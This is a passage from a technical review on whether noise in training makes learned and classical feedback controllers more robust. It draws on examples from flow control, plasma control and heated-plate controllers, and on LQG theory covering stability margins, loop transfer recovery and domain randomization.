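All these tests need many training runs. *Dynamical feedback control with operator learning for the Vlasov-Poisson system* (2025) reports six runs at one setting. Five of the resulting controllers behaved similarly under strong noise, and one performed worse. If one run in six typically turns out this way, a comparison of one run with training noise and one without would include exactly one such controller 28 percent of the time, and would then show a difference even if training noise had no effect.

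### What the control laws look like

A few studies do show the control law itself. Monga and Moehlis (2019), in *Supervised Learning Algorithms for Controlling Underactuated Dynamical Systems*, studied a controller that could only switch a push on or off. The plant was an oscillator with two resting positions, and the controller had to bring it to one of them from any start. For 50 random states, the researchers simulated a short step and stored whether the push should be on or off. In any new state, the controller takes a vote of the stored choices, each with weight

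exp(−d²/2τ)

where d is the distance to the stored state. The smoothing parameter τ sets how far a stored choice has influence: roughly 0.3 for τ = 0.1 and 0.9 for τ = 0.8.

Monga and Moehlis then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored states and to the state that the controller reads. At σ = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the map of on and off regions broke into many pieces. With τ = 0.8 it was much less fragmented. Both controllers nevertheless succeeded from all 1,000 random starts. The difference appeared only at higher noise:

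| Smoothing τ | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 89.9% | 78.6% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 9% |
| 1.6 | 100% | 83% | 64.1% | 68.7% | 95.6% |

In this study, the smoothing came from τ, while the noise made the map rougher. This need not contradict the argument that noise smooths a policy, because the noise worked differently here. Each stored state received one random error that stayed fixed, so an "on" state that landed among "off" states created an island unless enough neighbors outvoted it. In reinforcement learning, the errors are normally fresh at every step, so over many visits they can average out and blur the boundary. The fragmentation is therefore a warning about small, noisy data sets, but it is only weak evidence about noise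 injected into long training runs.

Agbo Bidi, Coron and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Control Theory*, give an example from reinforcement learning. They used PPO to control a simulated mosquito population by releasing sterile males. The policy received only the total numbers of males and females and chose a release rate each week. Its actions included a little random noise in both training and testing. The learned policy was still close to bang-bang, with only a thin transition between very large and very small releases. The researchers approximated it with a formula based on the ratio

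r = log(males)/log(females)

The formula orders the maximum release when r is at most 3 and the minimum when r is above 4, with a ramp in between. (Below 200 males, it uses 200 in place of the actual number.)

When the formula's minimum release was zero, the population cycled and never settled at zero. Agbo Bidi and colleagues were surprised to find that it did settle when they added a little noise to the releases. A release cannot be negative, so noise around zero can only add sterile males. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and negative values become zero, the average release is about 2. A constant minimum of 10 stabilized the population without any noise, so the formula had needed a small steady release, and noise was just one way to supply it.

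The researchers also tried a simpler rule with a single switch at r = 4 and no ramp. After 400 days, an average of about 690 insects remained, including eggs, compared with about 8,020 under the original formula. The simpler rule also releases more sterile males, so the sharp switch may not explain the improvement, but it clearly did no harm. The study shows that a policy trained with action noise can keep an almost abrupt switch, but it can't show what the noise changed because it has no policy trained on noise-free actions for comparison.

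In *Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov–Poisson equations*, Xia, Li and Mou (2026) make the opposite claim, that training noise produced something smoother. They trained a network to stabilize a simulated plasma by copying an expert controller that had complete information. The network received only the last 50 readings from each of four density sensors. It kept the plasma under control until about time 70 with accurate readings and about time 50 with noisy ones.

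Xia and colleagues then compared snapshots at time 80. The snapshot with noise of 0.05 has smoother large-scale structures than the one with noise of 0.02, which has sharp filaments. The researchers conclude that severe training noise implicitly regularized the network. But the snapshots show the positions and velocities of the plasma's particles after control had failed, not how the network's output depends on its readings. A smoother policy could have caused the difference, but so could a weaker one or one that failed at a different time. Comparing the two networks' local slopes on the same recorded readings would be a much better test.

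The paper's theory is more useful here because it predicts that a good policy should rely more on persistent features as noise increases. It bounds the smallest error a policy can achieve using the last k readings, taken at intervals of η. Two terms in the bound depend on k. One is proportional to σ²/k and the other to (kη)^(2p), where p is a whole number that depends on how smooth the plasma's initial state is. A longer history averages out more noise but includes older, less relevant readings. For p = 1, with everything else fixed, the best k grows as σ^(2/3), so raising the noise from 0.02 to 0.05 would make the best history about 1.8 times as long. Xia and colleagues did not check whether their trained networks gave more weight to older readings.

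### A persistent feature without training noise

The clearest example of a control law that relies on a persistent feature was apparently built without sensor noise. It comes from another experiment by Kong and Fresca, in which a simulated cylinder rotates to weaken the vortices behind it. The law is

a = 0.2·cos(φ − 164°)

where a is the rotation command and φ is the current stage of the vortex cycle. The controller works out φ from a filtered measurement of the lift force and its rate of change.

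Kong and Fresca derived the law before training any policy, although it resembles a summary of a trained one. They trained a neural network to predict the flow and used it to calculate how a small rotation would affect drag and lift at different stages of the cycle. They checked these effects against the full simulation, then fitted a cosine to them. They report no sensor noise in this process.

They then added noise to the lift measurement without adjusting the law. With accurate readings, the law reduced a combined score for drag and lift by 3.83 percent. With noise equal to 12, 29 and 59 percent of the signal's natural variation, the reductions were 3.83, 3.76 and 3.63 percent. The test used eight starting conditions but only one noise sequence for each combination of starting condition and noise level.

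The form of the law probably explains much of this robustness. The filter removes some of the fast noise, and a cosine has no jumps. An error of 10° in φ changes the command by at most 0.035, about a sixth of its maximum. Kong and Fresca also changed the 164° setting, which has the same effect as a fixed shift in φ. Performance varied smoothly, so the phase only needs to be roughly right. The reduction rose to 4.95 percent at 200°, while at 81° the law made the flow slightly worse than no control.

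Random variation in building the law mattered more than sensor noise. Three independent repetitions gave settings of 143.5°, 164.3° and 146.0°. The researchers estimate that a spread this large makes a difference of 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, four to five times the loss from the heaviest noise.

### Which links have been measured

Training noise works as its supporters propose only if it penalizes reliance on exact readings, the learner responds by finding a different kind of policy, and that policy is more robust. The smoothing argument proves that the penalty exists for small noise and suitable rewards. The cylinder law and the filtered switches are measured examples of the added robustness, at least against random sensor errors. The learner's shift to a different kind of policy is mostly inferred. None of these studies compared, across many seeds, the slopes or thresholds of reinforcement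 learning policies trained with and without sensor noise.

Researchers often infer from test scores that noise changes what a policy relies on. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) studied policies that round their inputs to a limited set of values. Under strong test noise, these policies did as well as ordinary ones or better. The paper's hypothesis is that rounding during training forces a policy to act consistently across neighboring values. This is plausible, but the policies also rounded their inputs during the tests, and rounding can remove small errors by itself. The scores therefore can't show whether training produced a better policy or the rounding filtered out some of the noise.

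The evidence on memory has a similar gap. *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) compared recurrent policies on control tasks with noisy readings. A design with a built-in Kalman filter performed most consistently. Good scores suggest a policy combines readings over time, but they don't show how many it combines or whether noisier training makes it combine more. Noisy experience alone also doesn't reliably teach a policy to filter. In *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020), a learner trained on readings from a real flow around a cylinder, and the researchers concluded it needed a separate Kalman filter.

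Some earlier experiments link training noise to what a controller relied on. Raffin and colleagues trained policies with one noisy sensor, and the policies learned to ignore that sensor. This changed what the policies relied on, but it was not a change in a threshold. Among the Khepera controllers, one that evolved without noise depended on exact turns, and one that evolved with double noise depended on the noise itself.

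## Does training noise prepare a policy for a new operating point?

As with the heated plate's thermometer, averaging reduces random errors but not a lasting offset. If a sensor has random errors of 0.1 and also reads 0.5 too high, averaging 100 readings cuts the random part to 0.01 and leaves the 0.5 offset unchanged.

Training with noise of 0.1 almost never exposes a policy to such an offset. A random error of 0.5 or more occurs about once in 1.7 million readings, and the next reading usually has a much smaller error.

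In the earlier example, the safety distance of 0.27 can still cover a small offset. Without an offset, the policy crosses the limit about 0.3 percent of the time. An offset of 0.1 toward the limit raises this to about 4 percent, and 0.2 raises it to 24 percent. At 0.5, the policy is almost always over the limit.

Noise in training can even make a policy worse at handling a shift. Take the drifting quantity from the earlier examples, which a memoryless policy pushes toward zero by k times the reading. Now add a constant push w at every step, like a steady load on a machine. The quantity settles, on average, where the correction balances the push:

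average error = w/k

The best k was 1 for training without noise and 0.095 for training with s = 10. The policy trained with heavy noise therefore responds more weakly, and a steady load moves the quantity more than ten times as far as it does under the policy trained without noise. If the sensor instead reads too high by b, the quantity settles at −b on average for any k, so the weaker response doesn't reduce this error.

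### The cylinder at other Reynolds numbers

A new operating point can also change how the plant responds to an action. For flow past a cylinder, the main measure of the operating point is the Reynolds number:

Re = (flow speed × cylinder diameter) / viscosity

As it rises, the vortices behind the cylinder become stronger and eventually more irregular.

Paris and colleagues trained their cylinder policies, which worked well despite sensor noise, at a Reynolds number of 120. They took the best of ten such policies and tested it at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 216 without retraining. Over this range the vortex frequency changes by about 18 percent, and the pressure fluctuations differ by a factor of two. The policy still reduced drag nearly as much as the best of ten policies trained for each Reynolds number. It transferred better to lower values than to higher ones, possibly because the sensors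 covered 75 percent of the region of recirculating flow behind the cylinder at 100 but only 55 percent at 216.

Sensor noise cannot explain this robustness, because the policy had trained without any. Paris and colleagues credit the way they scaled its inputs. They express every pressure relative to the speed and density of the oncoming flow, so the readings stay within the range the network was trained on. Vortices also take nearly the same time to travel from one sensor to the next. This scaling takes no extra work in a simulation. On a real vehicle, however, doubling the wind speed roughly quadruples the pressures, and the controller needs the wind speed to correct for that.

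In *Robust active flow control over a range of Reynolds numbers*, Tang, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained one policy at several operating points instead. Each episode used a Reynolds number of 100, 200, 300 or 400, chosen at random. The policy controlled four jets on the cylinder and received readings from 236 points in the flow. It reduced drag by 5.7, 21.6, 32.7 and 38.7 percent at the four training values, and it also worked at other values from 60 to 400. Most of these were close to a training value, since every number between 100 and 400 is within 50 of one.

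Training at several values made the policy slightly worse at 100, where an earlier policy trained only for that value had reduced drag by about 8 percent with a different set of jets. It helped at 400, where the policy trained at all four values removed most of the oscillation in drag. Policies trained only at 400 reduced average drag by a similar amount but left strong oscillations. However, Tang and colleagues did not test those policies at other values, so their results don't show that training at several values was necessary for transfer. Paris and colleagues suspect that training at several values added little, because both groups scaled their inputs in the same way.

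Newer results make this explanation look incomplete. In *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni (2026) tested cylinder policies trained at a Reynolds number of 100, 250 or 500 on the other two values. They used two learning algorithms and averaged over five training runs. No policy earned an acceptable reward away from its training value. Policies trained at 100 transferred worst, and those trained at 250 transferred best, though still poorly.

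The tests differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Botteghi and colleagues tried jumps of at least a factor of 2, while Paris and colleagues tried none larger than a factor of 1.8. Paris and colleagues also tested the best of ten policies instead of an average, and their reward penalized lift less heavily. A policy can therefore transfer well to nearby conditions and still fail farther away. The review *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) recommends naming the quantity varied and the range tested in any claim of generalization, because a policy can generalize well in one respect and fail in another.

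### Choosing inputs that change less

Kong and Fresca's simple cosine law supports the idea that the choice of inputs matters. They derived it at a Reynolds number of 100, and it also worked at 150, 200 and 250 without refitting. The law depends only on the stage of the vortex cycle, so its command stays the same if the lift force and its rate of change both double. The tests at the higher Reynolds numbers did not involve a neural policy.

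In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) used scaled inputs to control a box-shaped vehicle model in a wind tunnel. The model had two movable flaps and 64 pressure sensors at the back. The final policy was trained on data recorded at 15 and 17 meters per second. It reduced drag at every speed tested from 6 to 36 meters per second, though slightly less at the highest speed.

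Pressures at 36 meters per second are about 5.8 times as large as at 15. The policy received each pressure p as

p / (½ × air density × speed²)

which removes most of this difference. But the wake also oscillates about 2.4 times as fast, and scaling the pressures does not change that. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the policy the Reynolds number as an extra input. At higher speeds it moved the flaps faster and with a different strength. Some of this change may simply come from feedback, since the pressure readings themselves oscillate faster.

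This policy trained on a real machine, so its readings always contained sensor noise. That noise probably could not have prepared it for 36 meters per second, because random errors at 15 meters per second contain no information about how the pressures grow with speed.

Many tests change the noise and the operating point together. In *Hypersonic Flow Control* (2026), a policy for a simulated engine intake was trained at a Reynolds number of 5 million, then tested at 10 and 15 million with 10 percent sensor noise. It kept control, but the flow fluctuated more than in training. The paper attributes the larger fluctuations to both the noise and the stronger turbulence. The test shows that the policy can tolerate the two changes together, but not that exposure to either one prepared it for the other.

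### A simulated fusion plasma

Choi and colleagues used the same policy in separate tests of new targets, a biased sensor and changed plants. They simulated a plasma on the scale of ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France. The policy controlled the plasma's stored energy and its edge safety factor. The edge safety factor describes how tightly the magnetic field lines wind around the plasma near its edge, and it helps operators judge how close the plasma is to instability.

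The three actuators were the electric current in the plasma, the power of a heating beam, and the plasma's elongation (its height relative to its width). Their effects overlap. More current raises the stored energy but lowers the safety factor, more elongation raises both, and more beam power mainly raises the stored energy. Every half second, the policy received the three actuator settings, the two targets and the two measurements. It then changed each setting by a small amount, up to 5 megawatts for the beam.

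The training included slow random drifts but no measurement noise. Every two seconds, the simulation slightly changed the plasma's properties and the gap between each actuator's command and its actual output. These changes accumulated as random walks within set limits. The delivered beam power, for example, could drift up to 3.6 percent from the command. A typical change was only 0.29 percent, so a large error built up slowly and then lasted for many control steps, much more like a slowly changing load than sensor noise.

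The policy also trained across many operating points, because the targets varied between episodes and sometimes within them. On 100 new pairs of targets from the same range, its final error averaged 1.6 percent in stored energy and 1.9 percent in the safety factor. Both errors were within 5 percent in 85 cases. In 12 of the other 15, the beam was already at full power, so many of the misses were probably due more to the machine's limits than to the policy.

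In the sensor test described earlier, Choi and colleagues also tried offsets of 25 megajoules. The targets were 270 megajoules and a safety factor of 3.3 in every run, and the random disturbances were the same. The final values, in megajoules, were:

| Offset in the reading | Reading | True energy | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 268 | 318 | +18% |
| −25 | 271 | 296 | +10% |
| 0 | 272 | 272 | +1% |
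| +25 | 273 | 248 | −8% |
| +50 | 273 | 223 | −17% |

Judged by its readings, the policy succeeded every time. The safety factor also stayed within 5 percent of its target. But the true energy missed its target by about 95 percent of each offset in the readings. With Boyd's hand-designed heater controller, the plate's temperature is similarly off by about 91 percent of a thermometer's offset.

The last test changed the plant. Choi and colleagues replaced the model of how heat escapes from the plasma with one of two others, called CGM and QLKNN. They also changed the plasma's density, the conditions near its edge, and the share of beam power that it absorbs. This share rose from 40 percent in training to 85 percent with CGM and 100 percent with QLKNN. The table gives the root-mean-square error over both controlled quantities:

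| Plant | Targets inside the training range | Targets outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Training plant | 3.17% | not tested |
| CGM | 5.32% | 5.25% |
| QLKNN | 4.07% | 5.44% |

Each plant had its own targets, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, errors of about 5 percent are good after such large changes, and going outside the training range made little difference with CGM. As with the training plant, some of the remaining errors occurred where actuators had reached their limits.

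### What made the plasma policy robust?

Choi and colleagues report one policy from one training run and did not train another without the random walks, so their results cannot show whether the training noise prepared the policy for a new operating point. The walks seem too small to have prepared it directly for the new plants. They changed the delivered beam power by at most 3.6 percent, whereas the tests more than doubled the share of that power that the plasma absorbed.

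The design of the actions is a more likely reason. Since the policy only raises or lowers each setting, the setting is the running sum of its past changes. A policy that adds heat whenever the energy reading is below target will continue until the reading reaches the target, however much of the beam the plasma absorbs. If it instead chose the beam power directly from its training experience, it would supply far too much heat when absorption doubled.

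Another test supports this explanation. Choi and colleagues started the plasma in 12 different states and gave the policy the same targets each time. The policy came within 5 percent of both targets in every run, but the final beam power ranged from 13 to 44 megawatts, so it had not memorized one setting for each target. However, the safety factor ended 2 to 5 percent below its target in all 12 runs. Given enough time, a policy that kept adjusting until every error disappeared would not leave such a consistent gap.

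Researchers could find out what mattered by training policies with and without the random walks, and with either small changes or direct settings as the actions, repeating each training run several times. Training other policies with noisy measurements would test the claim about sensor noise, which this study doesn't address.

### Why following a biased sensor is correct feedback

A 50-megajoule jump in the energy reading could reflect a real change in the plasma or a sensor error, just as a low reading in the earlier example could reflect a cold room or a biased thermometer. Reducing the heat is right if the energy really rose, but it pulls a healthy plasma away from its target if the sensor is wrong. A policy that ignored the jump would pass the bias test but fail whenever the plasma really changed.

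Training with random offsets could teach a policy to compromise, but the benefit is limited. Suppose real disturbances typically change the stored energy by 50 megajoules, and sensor offsets are typically 25. Both average to zero and are independent. From its readings and settings, the policy can at best work out the sum of the two. If it corrects the whole sum, it removes the real disturbance completely but leaves a typical error of 25 from the sensor. The best compromise is to correct

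50² / (50² + 25²) = 80 percent

of the sum. This reduces the typical error only to about 22. The quadruped studied by Plozza and colleagues did benefit from training with offsets in its height map, perhaps because the robot's own movements gave it other information about the ground.

### Comparing the remedies

The heated plate shows what the main alternatives to training noise can fix. Boyd's controller supplies 80 − 10e watts, where e is the reading minus 150°F. The simplest improvement is to measure e from the current target. If the target drops to 120°F, the plate then settles at 123°F instead of staying at 150°F. The remaining error comes from the fixed 80 watts, since holding the plate at 120°F takes only 50.

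Integral action removes this error. The controller keeps a running sum S of all past errors and subtracts it from the power:

P = 80 − 10e − S

S grows by e at every step, so the power can stop changing only when e is zero. The table shows where the plate settles in three situations:

| Controller | Target lowered to 120°F | Fan on, target 150°F | Thermometer 12°F low, target 150°F |
|---|---|---|---|
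| Fixed target | 150°F | 143°F | 161°F |
| Input relative to target | 123°F | 143°F | 161°F |
| With integral action | 120°F | 150°F | 162°F |
| With integral action and the median of three thermometers | 120°F | 150°F | 150°F |

Integral action fully corrects for the changed load but makes the effect of the thermometer bias slightly worse, because it brings the false reading exactly to the target. Only the extra thermometers solve the bias problem. A disagreement between two thermometers would show that one is wrong but not which, and using their average would still leave the plate at 156°F. With three, taking the median keeps a single bad reading from throwing off the result, but it doesn't help if all three thermometers have the same fault.

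The running sum also needs a limit. Suppose the heater can supply at most 150 watts. With the fan on, the plate cannot get above 145°F, so the sum changes by 5 watts at every step and builds up 500 watts of unmet demand after 100 steps. When the fan stops, the controller keeps heating at full power until the plate is far above the 160°F safety limit. Engineers call this windup. The design by Choi and colleagues avoids it because each running sum is the actuator setting itself and cannot leave the actuator's range. Integral action can also make a loop less stable if the sum grows too quickly.

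Training across operating points is more flexible because the policy can learn a different response for each condition. Botteghi and colleagues tested this on a simulated chaotic system with eight sensors and eight actuators. They added a steady, wave-shaped force with a strength ranging from −0.25 to 0.25. A policy trained only at zero strength could not bring the system to its target at a strength of 0.216. A policy trained at 19 strengths from −0.225 to 0.225 could, even though 0.216 was not one of them.

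The second policy also received the strength of the force as an input, so part of its advantage may come from this information. A real controller would need to measure or estimate the strength. Training across conditions also requires the designer to know which conditions will vary and to simulate enough of them, which takes a lot of computation for flows at high Reynolds numbers.

Ordinary feedback fails completely under some changes. In *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025) simulated an unstable system in which the effect of an action regularly reversed, as if the heater sometimes cooled the plate. After a reversal, integral action would push in the wrong direction with increasing force. A learned policy reached the target but could not stay there when the reversals were slow, and it lost control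 when they were faster.

Saxena and colleagues controlled this system with extremum seeking, which adds a fast oscillation to the command and shifts the oscillation's timing according to a measured score. On average, this moves the system toward higher scores, at a rate that depends on the square of the action's effect. The square is never negative, so the method works whether the effect is positive or negative. It can be slow when there are many settings to adjust, so the researchers propose using a learned policy to find a good starting point and extremum seeking to follow later changes. The score must still be accurate, because if it came from a thermometer that reads 12°F low, the method would steadily drive the plate to the wrong temperature.

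## Does more noise in training give a larger stability margin?

That depends on where the noise enters. In one well-studied example, stronger random disturbances make the margin smaller, while random errors in actuator strength make it larger. A stability margin measures how far the gain or timing of a feedback loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. It usually concerns modest errors, smaller than the doubled beam absorption in the tokamak tests.

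### Gain, phase and disk margins

If the plate's heater delivers g times the power that Boyd's controller commands, the plate's distance from its settled temperature is multiplied by 0.9 − g at each step. With an accurate heater (g = 1), this factor is −0.1, so errors shrink quickly. The loop is stable as long as the factor stays between −1 and 1, so g can rise to 1.9, which is the upper gain margin. The lower margin is 0, because the plate also settles without any correction.

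The phase margin measures tolerance to delay. A delay shifts a repeating signal by a fraction of its cycle, measured in degrees, with 360 to a cycle. An example loop in *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) tolerates up to 3.6 times its normal gain and a phase shift of up to 29.1°, which is a delay of about 0.29 seconds at the frequency where the loop would start to oscillate. Typical design rules specify a factor of two in gain and 45° in phase.

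Real plants can differ from their models in gain and phase at the same time. Seiler and colleagues describe a loop that separately tolerates gains from 0.2 to 2.1 and phase shifts of 45°, but becomes unstable when both change slightly. They point out that simple hand-designed controllers rarely had this problem, but automatic optimization over a rich class of controllers can produce it. The disk margin covers combined changes. Venkataraman and Seiler express it as a number m above 1, meaning that the loop stays stable for every combination of gain and phase inside a disk whose gains run from 1/m to m. A loop with m close to 1 is fragile.

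### The best controller can be fragile

In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian with known variances, and the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. The best controller has an exact formula. A Kalman filter estimates the hidden state, and the command is a fixed multiple of the estimate. LQG is useful here because we can check whether the best policy is robust without relying on a learning algorithm to find it.

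If the sensors measure every quantity perfectly, the controller needs no filter, and engineers call the problem the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). Oranc and Phillips note in *Improving Stability Margins in Discrete-Time LQG Controllers* that a continuous-time LQR controller tolerates any increase in gain and at least 60° of phase shift. A controller that acts at intervals loses this guarantee, but its margins approach the continuous-time ones as the intervals shrink. Doyle (1978) reports in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no guaranteed margins remain once the controller includes a Kalman filter.

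Doyle's example has two quantities, each of which grows on its own:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The command u acts only on x₂, the sensor measures only x₁, and the same random disturbance w acts on both states. Venkataraman and Seiler use a version in which the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, with a process noise variance of 1,000 and a sensor noise variance of 1. The optimal controller keeps this plant stable only for gain factors from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and phase shifts below 0.070°, so an actuator that delivers 0.1 percent too much makes the loop unstable.

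Reinforcement learning finds the same kind of controller. The nearly optimal policy from the search described earlier tolerated gain factors from 0.9633 to 1.0109 and phase shifts of up to 0.331°. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the rewards exactly, so sampling errors cannot have caused these tiny margins. Better learning would not help either, because the optimal controller is even more fragile.

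### Disturbances outside the loop and errors inside it

Venkataraman and Seiler report that in Doyle's example, the stability margins shrink as the process noise in training grows, although one might expect stronger disturbances to produce a more robust controller.

A loop with a single quantity shows the difference between the two kinds of error:

x(t+1) = (a − gk)·x(t) + w(t)

Here, a is the plant's own growth per step, k is the strength of the policy's response, and g is the actuator's gain factor. Like random heat on the plate, the disturbance w makes x fluctuate more but does not change a − gk, which determines whether the loop is stable. A gain error changes a − gk, so its effect multiplies with each pass around the loop.

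With perfect readings, more process noise doesn't change the best policy. Doubling the variance of w doubles the variance of x for every stable k, so the same k is still best. This also holds for LQR problems with many state variables and a penalty on control effort.

Noise does change the best policy when the readings are imperfect. As in the earlier Kalman filter example, more process noise increases the weight on the latest reading, and more sensor noise reduces it. A lower weight makes the loop safer if the actuator is too strong, but less safe if it is too weak. Suppose x grows by 20 percent per step on its own, so a = 1.2. With perfect readings, the best k is 1.2, and the loop stays stable if the actuator's gain is between 0.17 and 1.83 times its nominal value. With very heavy sensor noise, the best k for a memoryless policy is about 0.37, and the stable range is 0.55 to 6 times nominal.

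### Varying the actuator's gain

Venkataraman and Seiler instead put the error inside the loop during training. They multiplied each command by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b. For Doyle's example, they tried b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and repeated the search 20 times at each value. Both the disk margin and the cost increased with b.

If δ stays constant throughout a long run, this works because the search has to find a controller other than Doyle's optimal one. At b = 0.1, the gain factor can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Doyle's controller is unstable over most of that range, so in many runs the deviations would grow without limit and the cost would be enormous.

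The second example is a simplified flexible aircraft, with a slow overall motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times as fast. The optimal controller has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of only 1.0091. The learned policies had six adjustable parameters and were too simple to reproduce this controller exactly. In 25 trials without gain variation, their costs ranged only from 0.0075 to 0.0085, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. The training cost is therefore a poor guide to how much gain error a policy can tolerate. As in the first example, varying the gain during training raised both the margins and the cost.

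Both plants are small and linear, and Venkataraman and Seiler leave the theory to later work. They also considered changing the reward. In Doyle's example, a designer who tries to fix poor control by penalizing deviations more heavily shrinks the margins further.

### Fictitious noise at the plant's input

An older method, loop transfer recovery, seems to contradict this because it restores margins by adding process noise. The designer computes the Kalman filter as if strong random noise entered the plant together with the command, whether or not the real plant has such noise. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) shows that this adjustment makes a loop with a filter behave more and more like one whose sensors measure every state.

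The difference is where the noise enters. In Doyle's example, the disturbance acts equally on both quantities, but the command acts only on x₂. The table gives the gain factors that the optimal controller tolerates under different noise assumptions. The calculation uses the continuous-time equations, so the first row differs slightly from the range Venkataraman and Seiler report.

| Noise assumed in the design | Gain factors tolerated |
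|---|---|
| Original noise | 0.973 to 1.0009 |
| Original process noise, variance × 1,000 | 0.985 to 1.00003 |
| Original sensor noise, variance × 1,000 | 0.905 to 1.007 |
| Process noise only at the command's entry point | 0.43 to 1.09 |
| The same, variance × 1,000 | 0.14 to 1.64 |

Raising the original process noise reduces the stability margin. Raising the sensor noise increases it, but an actuator that is 1 percent too strong still makes the loop unstable. Moving the process noise to the point where the command enters the system increases the margin far more, and raising the noise there increases it further.

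An actuator that delivers 1 percent too much has the same immediate effect as a disturbance added to the command. A filter designed for such disturbances responds to an unexpected reading mostly by correcting its estimate of x₂. In the last row of the table, this correction is about 22 times as large as the one to x₁. A filter designed for the original noise corrects both estimates equally, which is wrong for an actuator error.

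Ursu and Toader, in *About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator*, restate Doyle and Stein's condition for exact recovery. With Φ for the plant's own response, it is

K(I + CΦK)⁻¹ = B(CΦB)⁻¹

where K is the filter's correction, B describes where the command enters, and C describes what the sensors measure. If K is a very large multiple of B, the I hardly matters and the two sides nearly agree. Strong noise at the command's entry point pushes K toward this form.

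In its original form, the method requires as many sensors as actuators. The plant must also be minimum phase, which roughly rules out plants that first respond in the wrong direction. Oranc and Phillips add two drawbacks: the filter is no longer optimal for the real disturbances, and the loop responds to higher frequencies, where it may excite vibrations that are missing from the model. The noise is a setting for shaping the loop rather than a description of the plant, and a set of University of Washington lecture slides, *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)*, calls the technique "not even a stochastic control design method".

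This suggests that in reinforcement learning, random errors in the actuator's output may improve the stability margins of a policy with memory, even if the errors are just added to the command. They would do so by changing how the policy estimates hidden quantities. In an LQR problem, where nothing is hidden, such additive errors would leave the best policy unchanged.

### Multiplicative noise

Random errors that scale with the state or the command are called multiplicative noise. If the actuator's gain varies afresh at every step with variance β, the single-quantity loop multiplies x², on average, by

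(a − k)² + βk²

The second term penalizes strong responses however small the outside disturbances are. The best k is now a/(1 + β). For a = 1.2 and a typical gain error of 50 percent (β = 0.25), the best k falls from 1.2 to 0.96, and the highest gain factor the loop tolerates rises from 1.83 to 2.29. The lowest gain factor it tolerates also rises slightly, from 0.17 to 0.21.

Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, turn this idea into a guarantee. Suppose a loop multiplies its deviation by c plus a random error of variance α at each step, and the average squared deviation still shrinks to zero. Then the loop without the random error also tolerates any constant change in c of up to

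√(c² + α) − |c|

For c = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the guaranteed margin is about 0.21. The guarantee grows with the noise and disappears when α is zero. It is only a minimum, since a loop with c = 0.5 tolerates any change smaller than 0.5. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how much training with noise will enlarge the real margin.

Multiplicative noise in training also has an upper limit. In the single-quantity example, k can keep the average squared deviation bounded only if β is below 1/(a² − 1). For a plant that triples its deviation at every step, this limit is 1/8, or a typical gain error of 35 percent. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) scales the noise down until a stabilizing controller exists. The 2019 paper proves that policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that improves its score, still find the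 best controller under multiplicative noise. But they need smaller steps than they would without the noise, and more samples when they estimate that direction from simulated runs.

Those guarantees assume that the controller measures every quantity, which it does not in Doyle's example. Gravell, Shames and Summers (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, extend the method to incomplete and noisy measurements. They estimate a model and the uncertainty in each part of it from data, then design the controller with multiplicative noise of matching size. With this noise, the filter and the response to its estimate depend on each other, so the designer has to compute them together. In simulations, the resulting controllers could be considerably more robust than ones that treated the estimated model as exact.

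### Randomizing the whole plant

Domain randomization usually keeps each simulated plant fixed for a whole episode instead of changing it at every step. Since 2025, several papers have studied it for linear plants. Most of them again assume that every quantity is measured, so their proofs do not cover Doyle's example.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a simple case in which ignoring model error fails. A quantity really grows by 5 percent per step, but the estimate from experiments is 1 percent. Effort is expensive, so the best controller for the estimated plant removes only 4.24 percent per step, and the real quantity keeps growing by 0.76 percent. Adding process noise to the simulation would produce exactly the same controller. Randomizing the growth rate would not, because the long-run average cost is infinite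 if the controller fails to stabilize any appreciable share of the simulated plants. (Short training episodes weaken this effect, since a slowly growing deviation may cost little before the episode ends.)

In simulations by Fujinami and colleagues of a plant with three quantities, repeated with 500 random seeds, domain randomization and robust control, which designs for the worst plausible plant, both needed fewer experiments to stabilize the plant than a design that trusted the estimated model. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control. But Fujinami and colleagues could not prove domain randomization's advantage with little data. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, also note that optimizing the average lacks the rigorous stability guarantees of worst-case design.

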